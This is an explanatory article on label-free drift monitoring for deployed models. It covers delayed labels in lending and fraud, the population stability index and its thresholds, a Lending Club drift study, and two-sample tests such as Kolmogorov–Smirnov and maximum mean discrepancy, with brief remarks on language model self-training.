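# Label-free drift detection: from production machine learning to language model self-training

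## Monitoring a model before the correct answers arrive

Label-free monitoring means watching a deployed machine learning model using only its inputs and outputs, without the correct answers for new cases. A machine learning model is a function that developers fit to past examples and then apply to new ones. For example, it might take in a loan application and return a score. The correct answer for a case, such as whether the borrower repaid, is called its label. Developers have plenty of labels while they build the model because they already know the outcomes of past cases. Once the model is in use, it returns scores in milliseconds, but the labels may take years to arrive, and some never do. Meanwhile, the applicants or the economy may change in ways that make the scores worse.

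Without labels, engineers usually compare recent data with data from a period when the model worked well. This is quick and inexpensive, but it measures change in the data rather than loss of accuracy, which causes most of the field's difficulties.

### Why labels come late

In lending, labels become available only after a long wait. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* describes how the American credit-scoring company builds its score from two snapshots of a consumer's credit file, taken 24 months apart. The first snapshot provides the inputs, and payments over the following 24 months determine whether the consumer is labeled a good or a bad payer. By that definition, a score issued today has no label for two years. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the delay in consumer credit at 12 to 36 months.

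Rejected applicants never get a label, because a loan that was never made cannot default. Such a gap can be large. FICO found that among consumers with debt collections or adverse public records but no history of credit accounts, only 18.8% had any repayment behaviour to classify over the next 24 months. FICO also argues that these few probably differ from the rest, because a lender had already selected them. The labels that do arrive are therefore a skewed sample. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) notes that in credit and medical screening, accuracy measured on labelled cases can be biased when the model's own decisions determine which cases get labels.

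Fraud labels depend on somebody noticing the fraud. Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*, a payment company's guide for merchants, gives cardholders a general limit of 120 days from the transaction to dispute it, and 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, such as travel bookings. Solozobov gives a range of 30 to 180 days for fraud. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cites a much shorter figure from a 2015 paper by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who assume that labels are known after several days, once customers have had time to react. This assumption treats payments that nobody has disputed by then as legitimate. They probably are, but cardholders can still dispute them.

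The wait for labels varies most in medicine. A model that predicts death within 30 days, one of the tasks in the survey *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), has its label within a month. Other clinical outcomes may take years to appear, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. Even after a label arrives, it can mislead, because a doctor may respond to a high risk score with treatment that prevents the predicted outcome.

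*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) defines label latency as the time from a case's arrival to its label's arrival, and allows it to be zero, positive or infinite. For a lender, label latency is positive for applicants it accepts and infinite for those it turns down.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, describes both outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring of banks' models as products, clients and markets change. Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. If a loan's outcome takes two years to be known, this analysis covers only people who borrowed at least two years ago, so only monitoring covers current applicants.

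### The common procedure

Nearly every method in use follows the same steps:

1. Engineers choose a reference sample, the data they take as normal. It may be the training data, or the model's first months in service.
2. They collect a recent window. Prati and de Faria describe two ways to weight one. A sliding window counts the last W cases equally and drops everything older. Exponential fading multiplies the weight of every old case by a factor α at each step, which gives a memory of about 1/(1 − α) cases, or 100 cases when α is 0.99.
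3. They compute a statistic, one number for the difference between the two sets of data. They can do this for each input separately, for all inputs together, or for the model's outputs.
4. They compare the statistic with a threshold.
5. If it is over the threshold, somebody responds. Solozobov's list of responses runs from more manual review, through a more cautious decision policy, to a full rollback of the model. The Federal Reserve guidance mentions overlays (adjustments laid on top of a model's output) and redevelopment.

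Guan and colleagues write the label-free alarm as δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, where δ is the statistic, P_ref and P_cur are the reference and current distributions, and ε is the threshold. The same rule applies to the model's outputs, where it may compare the share of each predicted class or the model's average confidence. A shift in these outputs is called prediction-distribution drift.

When labels are available, the alarm instead goes off when a performance measure such as accuracy falls below its original value by more than a set margin. A bank can decide to tolerate a fall of two percentage points in accuracy because it can work out roughly what that would cost. It can't choose ε this way, because nobody knows in advance how many bad loans a δ of 0.15 corresponds to. Label-free thresholds therefore tend to come from convention or statistics.

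### Three ways the data can change

Write x for the inputs of a case and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the inputs, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with a given label. Each kind of shift changes one factor, and in the first two kinds the other factor stays the same.

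Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose a bank that used to lend to salaried people in their forties starts advertising to students. Its applicants are now younger and poorer, but an applicant with a given age, income and debt is as likely to default as before. The bank's model may still do worse if its training data included few students.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 5% to 10%, but the characteristics of defaulters and repayers stay the same within each group. If 40% of defaulters and 10% of repayers had missed a payment in the previous year, the share of all applicants with a missed payment rises from 11.5% to 13%. A monitor on that input would therefore have to detect a change of only 1.5 percentage points, although defaults have doubled. By Bayes' rule, the chance of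 default for an applicant with a missed payment has risen from about 17% to 31%, so a model fitted to the old rate now badly understates the risk. P(y | x) has changed too, but only because the default rate has changed.

Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and correct answer. For example, interest rates might rise, and borrowers with variable-rate loans might then default more often than people with identical applications did a year earlier. If the mix of applicants stays the same, the distribution of inputs does too, and so does the distribution of a fixed model's scores.

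No label-free statistic can detect that last case. Solozobov injected three kinds of artificial drift (covariate shift, pure concept drift and a mixture) into data on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, covering 11 years, and tracked four label-free measures of the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. The changes to the inputs moved the measures substantially, but pure concept drift left all four exactly unchanged in every window, because altering the labels doesn't affect the inputs or the scores. Solozobov therefore calls the result a structural verification rather than a discovery. A monitor can catch concept drift when it comes with a change in the inputs, as it may well do in practice, but the absence of an alarm is never evidence that P(y | x) has stayed the same.

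### Distances and tests

The statistic in step 3 can be a distance, which measures how large a change is, or a test statistic, which measures how easily chance could explain the change. People who set up monitors often treat them as interchangeable, but the two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data.

KL divergence (in full, Kullback–Leibler divergence) is a common distance, though not a distance in the strict geometric sense. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over outcomes of p ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that P and Q give to the outcome. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose that a model declined 10% of applicants in the reference sample and declines 20% in the recent window. There are two outcomes, decline and approve, so the divergence of the recent distribution from the reference is

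0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.1386 − 0.0942 = 0.0444

Swapping the two distributions gives

0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) = −0.0693 + 0.1060 = 0.0367

KL(P‖Q) generally differs from KL(Q‖P), so anyone who reports a KL divergence has to state the direction. The population stability index, the standard measure in credit scoring, adds the two directions. KL(P‖Q) is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that Q rules out, which happens easily with real data when a new category appears.

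A test assumes that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. If engineers raise an alarm whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less, they will get false alarms in at most 5% of windows without any real change. The table treats the reference decline rate of 10% as exactly known and gives the probability of at least the observed number of declines.

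| Recent applications | Declined | Share declined | KL divergence from reference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.0444 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.0444 | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 10,500 | 10.5% | 0.00014 | below 0.000001 |

The first two rows have the same distance but different p-values, because four declines out of 20 could easily be luck. In the last row the decline rate has barely changed, but the window is so large that chance is a very unlikely explanation. A busy service has windows of that size every day. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues (2022), who monitored supply-chain models in production with a series of Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which use the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. All of the tests were highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

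The opposite failure is a lack of power, which is the probability that a test raises the alarm when a change of a given size is real. With 50 applications and a cut-off of 0.05, the test raises the alarm only if there are at least ten declines. If the true decline rate has doubled to 20%, that happens in only about 56% of windows. With 200 applications, the power is about 99%. A short window gives quicker alarms but misses more real changes, and a lender with few applicants cannot avoid this by choosing a better statistic. Testing many inputs at once also produces more false alarms. A bank that tests 40 inputs every month at the 5% level can expect up to two false alarms a month.

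Using both a statistical test and a distance measure is sensible, because the test helps rule out noise and the distance helps rule out changes too small to matter. Neither measures whether the model now makes more mistakes.

### What practitioners monitor

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent survey. It reviews 136 studies, of which 100 are academic papers and 36 are gray literature (tool documentation, company blogs and white papers). It does not cover language models.

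Naveed and colleagues found that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was the most common measure of input drift, used in 19 studies. KL divergence was used in 12 and the population stability index in nine. Seventeen studies used a custom statistic, which suggests the field has not settled on a standard measure. Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance popular in research on image models, appeared in only one. That count probably understates its use, since they excluded papers that only present a detection method. They also found that gray literature cites distances more often than academic work does. These figures count publications, so they are at best a rough guide to what companies use.

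Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" to mean a shift in the model's predictions in one place and a change in the true labels in another. Engineers can measure a shift in predictions on the day it happens, but they can't measure a change in the true labels until those labels arrive.

About half of the studies need no labels: 52% of the academic ones and 36% of the gray. (The review's own summary says "majority", which its count does not quite support.) When labels are missing and engineers want an estimate of performance rather than of drift, the review finds them doing one of the following:

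- tracking the model's confidence, or the entropy of its outputs, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers;
- running a second model trained for the same task and counting disagreements;
- training a separate model to predict the first one's errors.

Each of these replaces the missing label with another model's output or with the model's own confidence, and a confident model can be wrong. The evidence that they work in production is limited. Only 13% of the 136 studies included an evaluation in industry or with practitioners, and nearly a quarter offered no evaluation beyond a small example.

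### When the model moves too

In a self-training loop, developers repeatedly train a model on its own outputs, or on rewards that the model computes from them. In a typical round, a language model generates answers to a set of questions, a rule selects which answers to trust, and training makes those answers more likely in the next round. A pseudo-label is an answer from the model that training treats as correct. Correct labels usually never arrive in such a loop, so pseudo-labels take their place.

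In ordinary monitoring, the model stays fixed between retrainings, so if a credit model's scores shift, the applicants must have changed. In a self-training loop, the model changes too. Developers can remove covariate shift completely by asking the same thousand questions in every round, but the distribution of answers will still change, because training is meant to change it. A shift may therefore mean that the model has improved or that it is collapsing onto a few answers, and the size of the shift alone cannot distinguish the two.

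## A credit scorecard and the population stability index

A credit scorecard assigns points based on an applicant's characteristics, such as current debt or time at the present address, and the total corresponds to an estimated probability of default. According to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners, developers normally build one from at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applications. They start with up to several hundred characteristics and keep the few that best separate good payers from bad.

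Lenders had such models by the 1940s. The OCC (1997), which supervises US national banks, reported that use of the models had grown enormously in all forms of retail credit. It told banks to revalidate their scorecards regularly, and criticized some for using them on products and in regions that the original data didn't cover without checking that they worked there.

Checking a scorecard's predictions takes a year or more. In the meantime, a bank can check whether its current applicants resemble the people in the development sample, usually with the population stability index (PSI). *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the PSI to a 1994 textbook by E. M. Lewis, who coined the name. The index compares two populations and doesn't measure whether any prediction came true. By 2007 the FDIC listed it among the tests that banks sometimes use, but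 overstated its value by telling examiners that it "helps identify and measure erosion in the model's predictive power".

Banks compute the index for the scores, divided into bands, and for each feature separately. Du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023) describe both uses in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. They write that a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, and that a large lender may rescore millions every month to set its loan-loss provisions. A high value can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve, according to Yurdakul (2018) in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*.

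### The formula

Suppose there are B bins. Let q_i be the share of the reference sample in bin i, and p_i the share of recent cases. Then

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) ln(p_i / q_i)

An example scorecard has four score bands, each of which held 25% of the applicants in the reference sample. This quarter, the bands hold 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of applicants.

| Score band | Reference | Recent | Difference | ln(recent/reference) | Product |
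|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.0511 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | 0.182 | 0.0091 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | +0.10 | 0.336 | 0.0336 |

The products add up to 0.105. None of them can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign.

Multiplying out the bracket gives two sums, Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i) and Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i). These are the KL divergences in the two directions, here 0.0512 and 0.0538. Statisticians have known their total, a symmetrized KL divergence, as the Jeffreys divergence since the 1940s. Burakov and Sudjianto (2026), in *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, point out that credit analysts also use this formula to rank features, applying it to good and bad borrowers instead of old and new ones and calling the result the "information value".

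Because of this symmetry, the PSI doesn't show the direction of a shift. If high scores mean low risk, the applicants in the table have become safer. Had the shares moved the other way, to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the PSI would still be 0.105. Anyone who receives an alarm has to look at the bands to find out whether risk has fallen or risen.

### Bins, and what happens when one is empty

The PSI depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries. If the analyst merges the four bands into two, the shares for the same applicant data go from 50/50 to 35/65, and the PSI drops to 0.093, below the usual first warning level of 0.10. Merging bins can never raise the index, and the index ignores movement within a bin. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore advise banks to also test the ungrouped data for early signs that a feature is drifting toward a boundary.

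Narrow bins, by contrast, hold few cases, so their shares fluctuate by chance. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend bins that hold equal numbers of cases or follow the bank's rating grades, with at least five expected cases in each. Ten to 20 bins are typical in credit risk.

An empty bin can make the PSI infinite. If nobody in the reference sample had a very large outstanding balance but one recent applicant does, the logarithm in the formula is infinite, and so is the PSI. This happened to du Pisanie and colleagues in a simulation, on a feature whose distribution they had not changed.

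The workarounds for an empty bin are all somewhat arbitrary. One is to replace the zero with a small constant, but the result depends on the constant. If the bin held 1% of the reference sample, it adds 0.046 to the PSI with a constant of 0.0001 and 0.092 with a constant of 0.000001. Potgieter and colleagues define the PSI so that it skips any bin with no recent cases. A bin that falls from 10% to nothing then adds zero, even though a fall to 0.1% would add 0.46. Merging the empty bin with its neighbour is safer. Karasan and Hekimoğlu also suggest the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each sample with the average of the two and stays finite when only one sample has an empty bin.

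### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Lewis's book also supplied the thresholds. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25. Some users set the upper threshold at 0.2, as does Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software. Potgieter and colleagues note that Lewis did not tie the thresholds to a defined amount of change or to sampling error. Yurdakul objects that banks apply them without reference to error rates.

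Those error rates are easy to work out. If nothing has changed, and the reference and recent samples hold n and m cases, then approximately

PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

Here χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, the sum of B − 1 squared standard normal variables. Its average is B − 1. The PSI of an unchanged population is therefore never expected to be zero, and it is larger with more bins and smaller with more cases. (Minitab's help page has the sample-size effect backwards, at least for an unchanged population.)

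With ten bins and two samples of 200, the factor multiplying the chi-square variable is 0.01. The PSI therefore exceeds 0.10 when a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom exceeds 10. This would lead to an unnecessary investigation in 35% of comparisons where the population has not changed. The next table repeats the calculation for ten bins and other sample sizes.

| Cases in each sample | Average PSI with no change | Chance of passing 0.10 | PSI that a 5% test would flag |
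|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 83% | 0.34 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.17 |
| 400 | 0.045 | 1.8% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | about 1 in 10 million | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.00018 | practically zero | 0.00034 |

The approximation is rough for small samples, and Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least 400 cases in each sample. It is still fairly close at 200, where their simulated PSI exceeded the 5% cut-off in 5.6% of sample pairs with no underlying change.

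The threshold of 0.10 matches a conventional 5% test only when each sample has about 340 cases. With larger samples, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.10 less than 5% of the time. Karasan and Hekimoğlu also simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the mean of a normal distribution. A PSI test at the 5% level detected it in 32% of trials with 200 cases per sample and in 96% with 1,000. The true PSI of this shift is only about 0.06, so a bank with a million customers and a threshold of 0.10 would not flag it.

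In large samples, a significance test flags changes too small to matter to a lender. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% to 50.5% male, in samples of 100,000. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is 0.15%, but the PSI is only 0.0001.

Burakov and Sudjianto propose error bars instead. Their standard error for the PSI is the square root of Σ (p_i − q_i)² (1/n_i + 1/m_i), where n_i and m_i are the numbers of cases in bin i. They computed a weekly PSI for the number of credit inquiries in data from Home Credit, a consumer lender. The PSI jumped in April 2020, when lockdowns cut applications to as few as 82 in one week, and its error band was very wide. A smaller rise began in May, and its error band stayed above zero. They treat only the second rise as drift, which is likely right because it lasted for weeks.

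Their rule of acting when the band excludes zero can cause frequent false alarms, because the PSI cannot be negative and noise always pushes it up. When the population has not changed, their formula puts zero outside the 95% band whenever the chi-square variable is above 3.84. The probability of this is 5% with two bins but 92% with ten, regardless of sample size. With ten bins, the cut-off should be 16.9 to keep the probability at 5%.

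### The Population Resemblance Statistic

Potgieter and colleagues want a test that asks whether the population has changed by more than the bank can tolerate. Their Population Resemblance Statistic is

PRS = Σ (p_i − q_i)² / q_i

The PRS is Pearson's chi-square statistic divided by the number of recent cases. For the four score bands, the PRS is 0.100 and the PSI is 0.105. The two are nearly equal for small shifts, but the PRS stays finite when a bin has no recent cases, and it follows its theoretical distribution more closely than the PSI does in small samples.

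The larger change is in the thresholds. Potgieter and colleagues say that a population resembles the reference if no bin's share differs from its reference share by more than a tolerance δ. The bank then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses δ and a multiplier M, such as 2, so that a shift beyond Mδ is serious.
2. It finds the worst population that δ still allows, in which half the bins have gained δ and the other half have lost it.
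3. It sets the red line, above which it rebuilds the model, so that a population at this worst case crosses it only 5% of the time.
4. It sets the amber line, above which it monitors more closely, so that the worst population allowed by Mδ stays below it only 10% of the time.

The calculation uses the non-central chi-square distribution, which describes the statistic when the population has moved. Its extra parameter, λ, measures how far it has moved. For an even number of bins, the worst case in step 2 has λ = nδ² Σ 1/q_i, where n is now the number of recent cases because this method treats the reference shares as exactly known.

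These are the lines for bins of equal size and the settings that Potgieter and colleagues used on portfolios from a large South African financial company:

| Cases | Bins | δ, in percentage points | Amber above | Red above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 4.0 | 0.074 | 0.257 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.031 | 0.049 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.0077 | 0.0122 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.0039 | 0.0044 |

This works well in small portfolios. In one set of 50 borrowers, ten were expected in each of five grades, and the actual counts were 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. The PSI of 0.31 would call for a rebuild under Lewis's rule, but the PRS gives amber, which seems reasonable with so little data.

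The repair mostly fails in large portfolios, because the recommended δ is a multiple of the standard error of a bin's share and so shrinks as the sample grows. With equal bins, n then cancels out of λ, and both lines fall in proportion to 1/n, as the cut-off of an ordinary significance test does. The red line is four times lower at 2,000 cases than at 500. One of the bank's portfolios had 10,000 borrowers in 20 grades that should have held 500 each. The actual counts ran from 440 to 572, so every grade held between 4.4% and 5.7% of borrowers instead of 5%. The PRS was red even though the PSI was only 0.0045, a shift that seems too small for any bank to rebuild a model over.

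Potgieter and colleagues also criticize the PSI because a moderate shift, with a true value of 0.1, almost never produces a PSI above 0.25 in samples of 500. But Lewis's rule calls only for an investigation at 0.1, so this result is consistent with the rule.

### The case for a fixed measure of size

The framework does let a bank set δ itself, which is probably its most useful feature. If no bin's share differs from its reference share by more than δ, then the overall default rate differs from that of the reference population by at most δ times the sum of the bins' default rates. Potgieter and colleagues use this bound to connect δ to losses. Suppose ten bins have default rates that average 5%, for a sum of 0.5. If no bin's share has moved by more than one percentage point, the portfolio's default rate has moved by at most half a percentage point, a change the bank can express in money. The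 bound assumes that the default rate within each bin has stayed the same, which cannot be confirmed by monitoring the bins' shares.

The argument for a fixed measure is that a bank's losses depend on how far its applicants have changed, not on how many it has counted. A lender with 200 applicants and one with 100,000 face the same proportional loss from the same shift, though the smaller lender is less sure that the shift happened. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, reject the PSI both as a test and as an intuitive measure of difference. They prefer to take the largest relative change in any bin and compare it with a limit that the bank sets according to what it could lose. Small bins dominate this measure, however. In a later simulation by du Pisanie and colleagues, a feature with an unchanged distribution reached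 0.24, above a limit of 0.2, because one bin had grown from about 3% to 3.7% by chance.

Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest measuring the overlap between the two distributions, Σ min(p_i, q_i). For the four score bands it is 0.85, which means that 15% of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old distribution. The overlap is easier for a credit committee to understand than the population stability index because it doesn't involve a logarithm.

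Another option is to base the thresholds on a system's own history. *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at the job site Indeed compare the scores of each retrained model with those of the previous version. Across eight transitions, the PSI stayed between 0.023 and 0.085, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value was zero every time. Chen and colleagues set the limits for their own variant of the PSI at the 90th and 99th percentiles of past values, so an alarm at least means that the change is unusual for that system.

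Two more simulations by du Pisanie and colleagues show that a larger PSI does not always mean a more harmful shift. Each had 10,000 customers and ten features. In the first, two features changed in ways that offset each other. Their PSIs were 0.095 and 0.205, which triggered a warning, but the average probability of default fell from 9.92% to 9.69%. In the second, six features shifted by five percentage points each, mostly toward higher risk. No finite feature PSI exceeded 0.025, and the groups of predicted default probabilities had a PSI of 0.0055. The population passed the check, but its average probability of default rose to 10.67%. Each simulation ran only once, so some of these movements may be noise.

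### Eleven years of Lending Club loans

Solozobov's study of 1.37 million Lending Club loans, issued from 2008 to 2018, tests the PSI alongside other monitors on a much larger scale. Solozobov trained a logistic regression on the 2008 loans, left it unchanged, and compared each later year with 2008. Four monitors had fixed thresholds:

- the PSI of the scores, above 0.25;
- the PSI of the input features, above 0.25;
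- the entropy of the predictions, above 0.5;
- a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic on the model's confidence, above 0.15.

In Solozobov's unaltered data, the feature PSI was already 0.51 in 2009, twice its threshold, and it reached 1.96 in 2018. The score PSI rose from 0.014 in 2009 to 1.03 in 2013. Each year had thousands of loans, so sampling noise explains almost none of this. The borrowers had changed, and the yearly default rate went from 13% to as much as 27%. But all four alarms stayed on from 2012 through 2018, so a bank could not have used them to tell what happened in any one of those years. A bank that updated its model and reference sample along the way would have had fewer alarms.

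Solozobov then damaged the data in three ways. The first added random noise to income, debt-to-income ratio, and the use of revolving credit. The noise's standard deviation was 0.3 times the feature's own in 2009, rising to 2 times from 2013. The second added the same noise and also flipped between 2% and 20% of the labels, turning defaults into repayments and vice versa. The third left the features alone and flipped 3% of the labels in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013.

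The noise raised the feature PSI by up to 1.84 above its undamaged value, and the score PSI by up to 0.92. Solozobov needed both versions of the data to measure these differences, and a bank would have only the damaged one. The damage changed the status of only one monitor, in one year, when the score PSI crossed its threshold in 2011 instead of 2012. In 2013 the entropy and confidence measures even moved slightly back toward normal. The noise is not a clean example of covariate shift, as Solozobov acknowledges, because a scrambled income figure has a weaker relation to default than a true one.

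No monitor responded to the flipped labels, with or without the noise. Yet if the flips in the third version affected good and bad 2013 loans at the same rate, they roughly doubled that year's default rate, from 16% to 33%. Solozobov reports the same pattern in a companion study of 590,540 online payments, where the undamaged data were stable and the feature PSI stayed below 0.07.

### Why no setting can remove the zero

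Each monitor computes a statistic T from the inputs x and the model's outputs f(x). Since f is fixed, T depends only on x. Flipping the labels could therefore change T only if the code leaked them into the monitors, and the experiment was partly a check for such a leak.

In a working bank, the readings would vary from month to month because each month brings new applicants. But if concept drift doesn't change the distribution of x, it doesn't change the distribution of T either, so an alarm is as likely with the drift as without it. With ten bins and two samples of 200, the scorecard's index exceeds 0.10 in 35% of comparisons when nothing has changed. That rate would stay the same if every applicant's risk of default doubled overnight and the applications looked the same. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would raise the probability of an alarm equally in both situations.

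The same reasoning applies to any other choice of bins, distance or weights, and to any combination of monitors, because all of these depend only on x. It also applies to estimators that predict the model's errors from its inputs. Adding a feature helps only if its distribution happens to change along with the risk.

Detecting this kind of drift requires information that depends on y. Solozobov recommends periodic audits on labeled cases. Missed payments in the first few months of new loans are an early and incomplete form of the label, and a lender can track them too.

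## Image classifiers and two-sample tests

A credit scorecard uses few features, so a bank can sort applicants into bins and count them. Binning doesn't work for an image classifier, which takes in hundreds or thousands of pixel values. Researchers who monitor such a model usually reduce each image to a short list of numbers, then run a two-sample test, which assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of this procedure on two collections of small images. The benchmark appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2019, and other researchers were still rerunning parts of it in October 2026.

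### Why bins fail for images

One of the two collections is MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 gray pixels. Even if each pixel is recorded only as dark or light, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. In a histogram with a bin for each possible image, hardly any two images would share a bin, so the population stability index would be infinite even if nothing had changed.

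Binning each pixel separately avoids the empty bins but ignores how pixels relate to each other. Suppose two pixels are each dark in half the images and light in the rest, in both samples. They always match in the reference sample and always differ in the recent one. Every recent image then has a combination that never occurs in the reference sample, but each pixel's index is still zero.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, many times over

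The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two samples of a single variable without bins. Let F(z) be the share of a sample at or below the value z. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If nothing has changed, Z follows a known distribution whatever the shape of the data, which gives a p-value directly. With n and m cases in the two samples, a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when Z exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). For two samples of 1,000 images each, the threshold is a gap of 6.1 percentage points.

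An engineer who tests all 784 pixels at the 5% level can expect up to 39 false alarms per comparison. With the Bonferroni correction, the engineer raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the significance level and K is the number of tests. The probability that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false alarm is at most K × α/K = α. For 784 pixels, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.000064, and the gap needed in samples of 1,000 rises to 10.2 points, compared with 7.7 points for ten tests.

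Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because it is valid however the tests depend on each other. It is stricter than necessary when the tests are strongly correlated, as they are for neighboring pixels that tend to be dark together. It also doesn't help the tests detect changes in the relations between variables. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran tests on artificial data streams in which the inputs keep their distribution but the rule that assigns classes changes. They gave every test the correct class as an extra column, so this was not label-free monitoring. In two of the five families of streams, tests that combined the columns detected all of the changes, while column-by-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected none.

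### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the variables at once. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. A Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. If two samples come from the same distribution, a case from one should on average be as similar to cases from the other as to cases from its own. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula

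MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here E is an average, x and x′ are independent draws from one distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the other. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, taken over a certain class of smooth functions. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so with enough data it can detect any change in the inputs. Other kernels can miss changes. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance.

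For example, let the reference sample X be {0, 1}, the recent sample Y be {2, 3}, and the kernel be exp(−(x − y)²/2). The similarity of two points is then 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3.

- Within X, the average over all four ordered pairs is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. The average within Y is the same.
- Between X and Y, the average is (0.135 + 0.011 + 0.607 + 0.135)/4 = 0.222.
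- The squared MMD is 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 = 1.16.

This is the biased estimate. It includes each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and raises the result. The unbiased estimate leaves those pairs out and gives 0.77.

Judging whether 1.16 or 0.77 is large requires a comparison. A permutation test provides one by pooling the four points, ignoring which sample each came from, and recomputing the statistic for every way of splitting them into two pairs.

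| Split | Biased MMD² | Unbiased MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.22 | −0.64 |

Each row stands for two of the six splits, because either pair can be X. If nothing has changed, all six are equally likely, so the biased estimate averages 0.65 and the unbiased one averages zero. Two of the six splits give the observed value, which is the largest, so the p-value is 2/6, or 1/3. With two cases in each sample, the p-value can never be lower, however far apart the samples are. An alarm at the 5% level needs at least four cases per sample, since eight cases can be split evenly in 70 ways and 2/70 is 0.029.

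For larger samples there are too many splits to list, so software shuffles the data at random B times. If T of the shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the original split does, the p-value is (T + 1)/(B + 1), as Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) explain in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001.

The test has its nominal false-alarm rate only if the order of the cases carries no information. Consecutive camera frames break this condition because they resemble each other, so a window of them differs from the reference more than a shuffled window would. Rabanser and colleagues left such data to future work.

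MMD is also slow because it compares every case with every other, so doubling the samples quadruples the work. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on no more than 1,000 recent images. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) says that most two-sample detectors repeat a computation over the whole reference sample for every new window, and perform worse if they use only part of it.

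### Bandwidth and dimension

The 2 in the example's exponent sets the kernel's bandwidth, the distance over which two points count as similar. If the bandwidth is tiny, no two different points count as similar. Every split in the example then has a biased MMD² of 1, so the p-value is 1. If the bandwidth is huge, the MMD does little more than compare the two averages, so it misses a change in spread.

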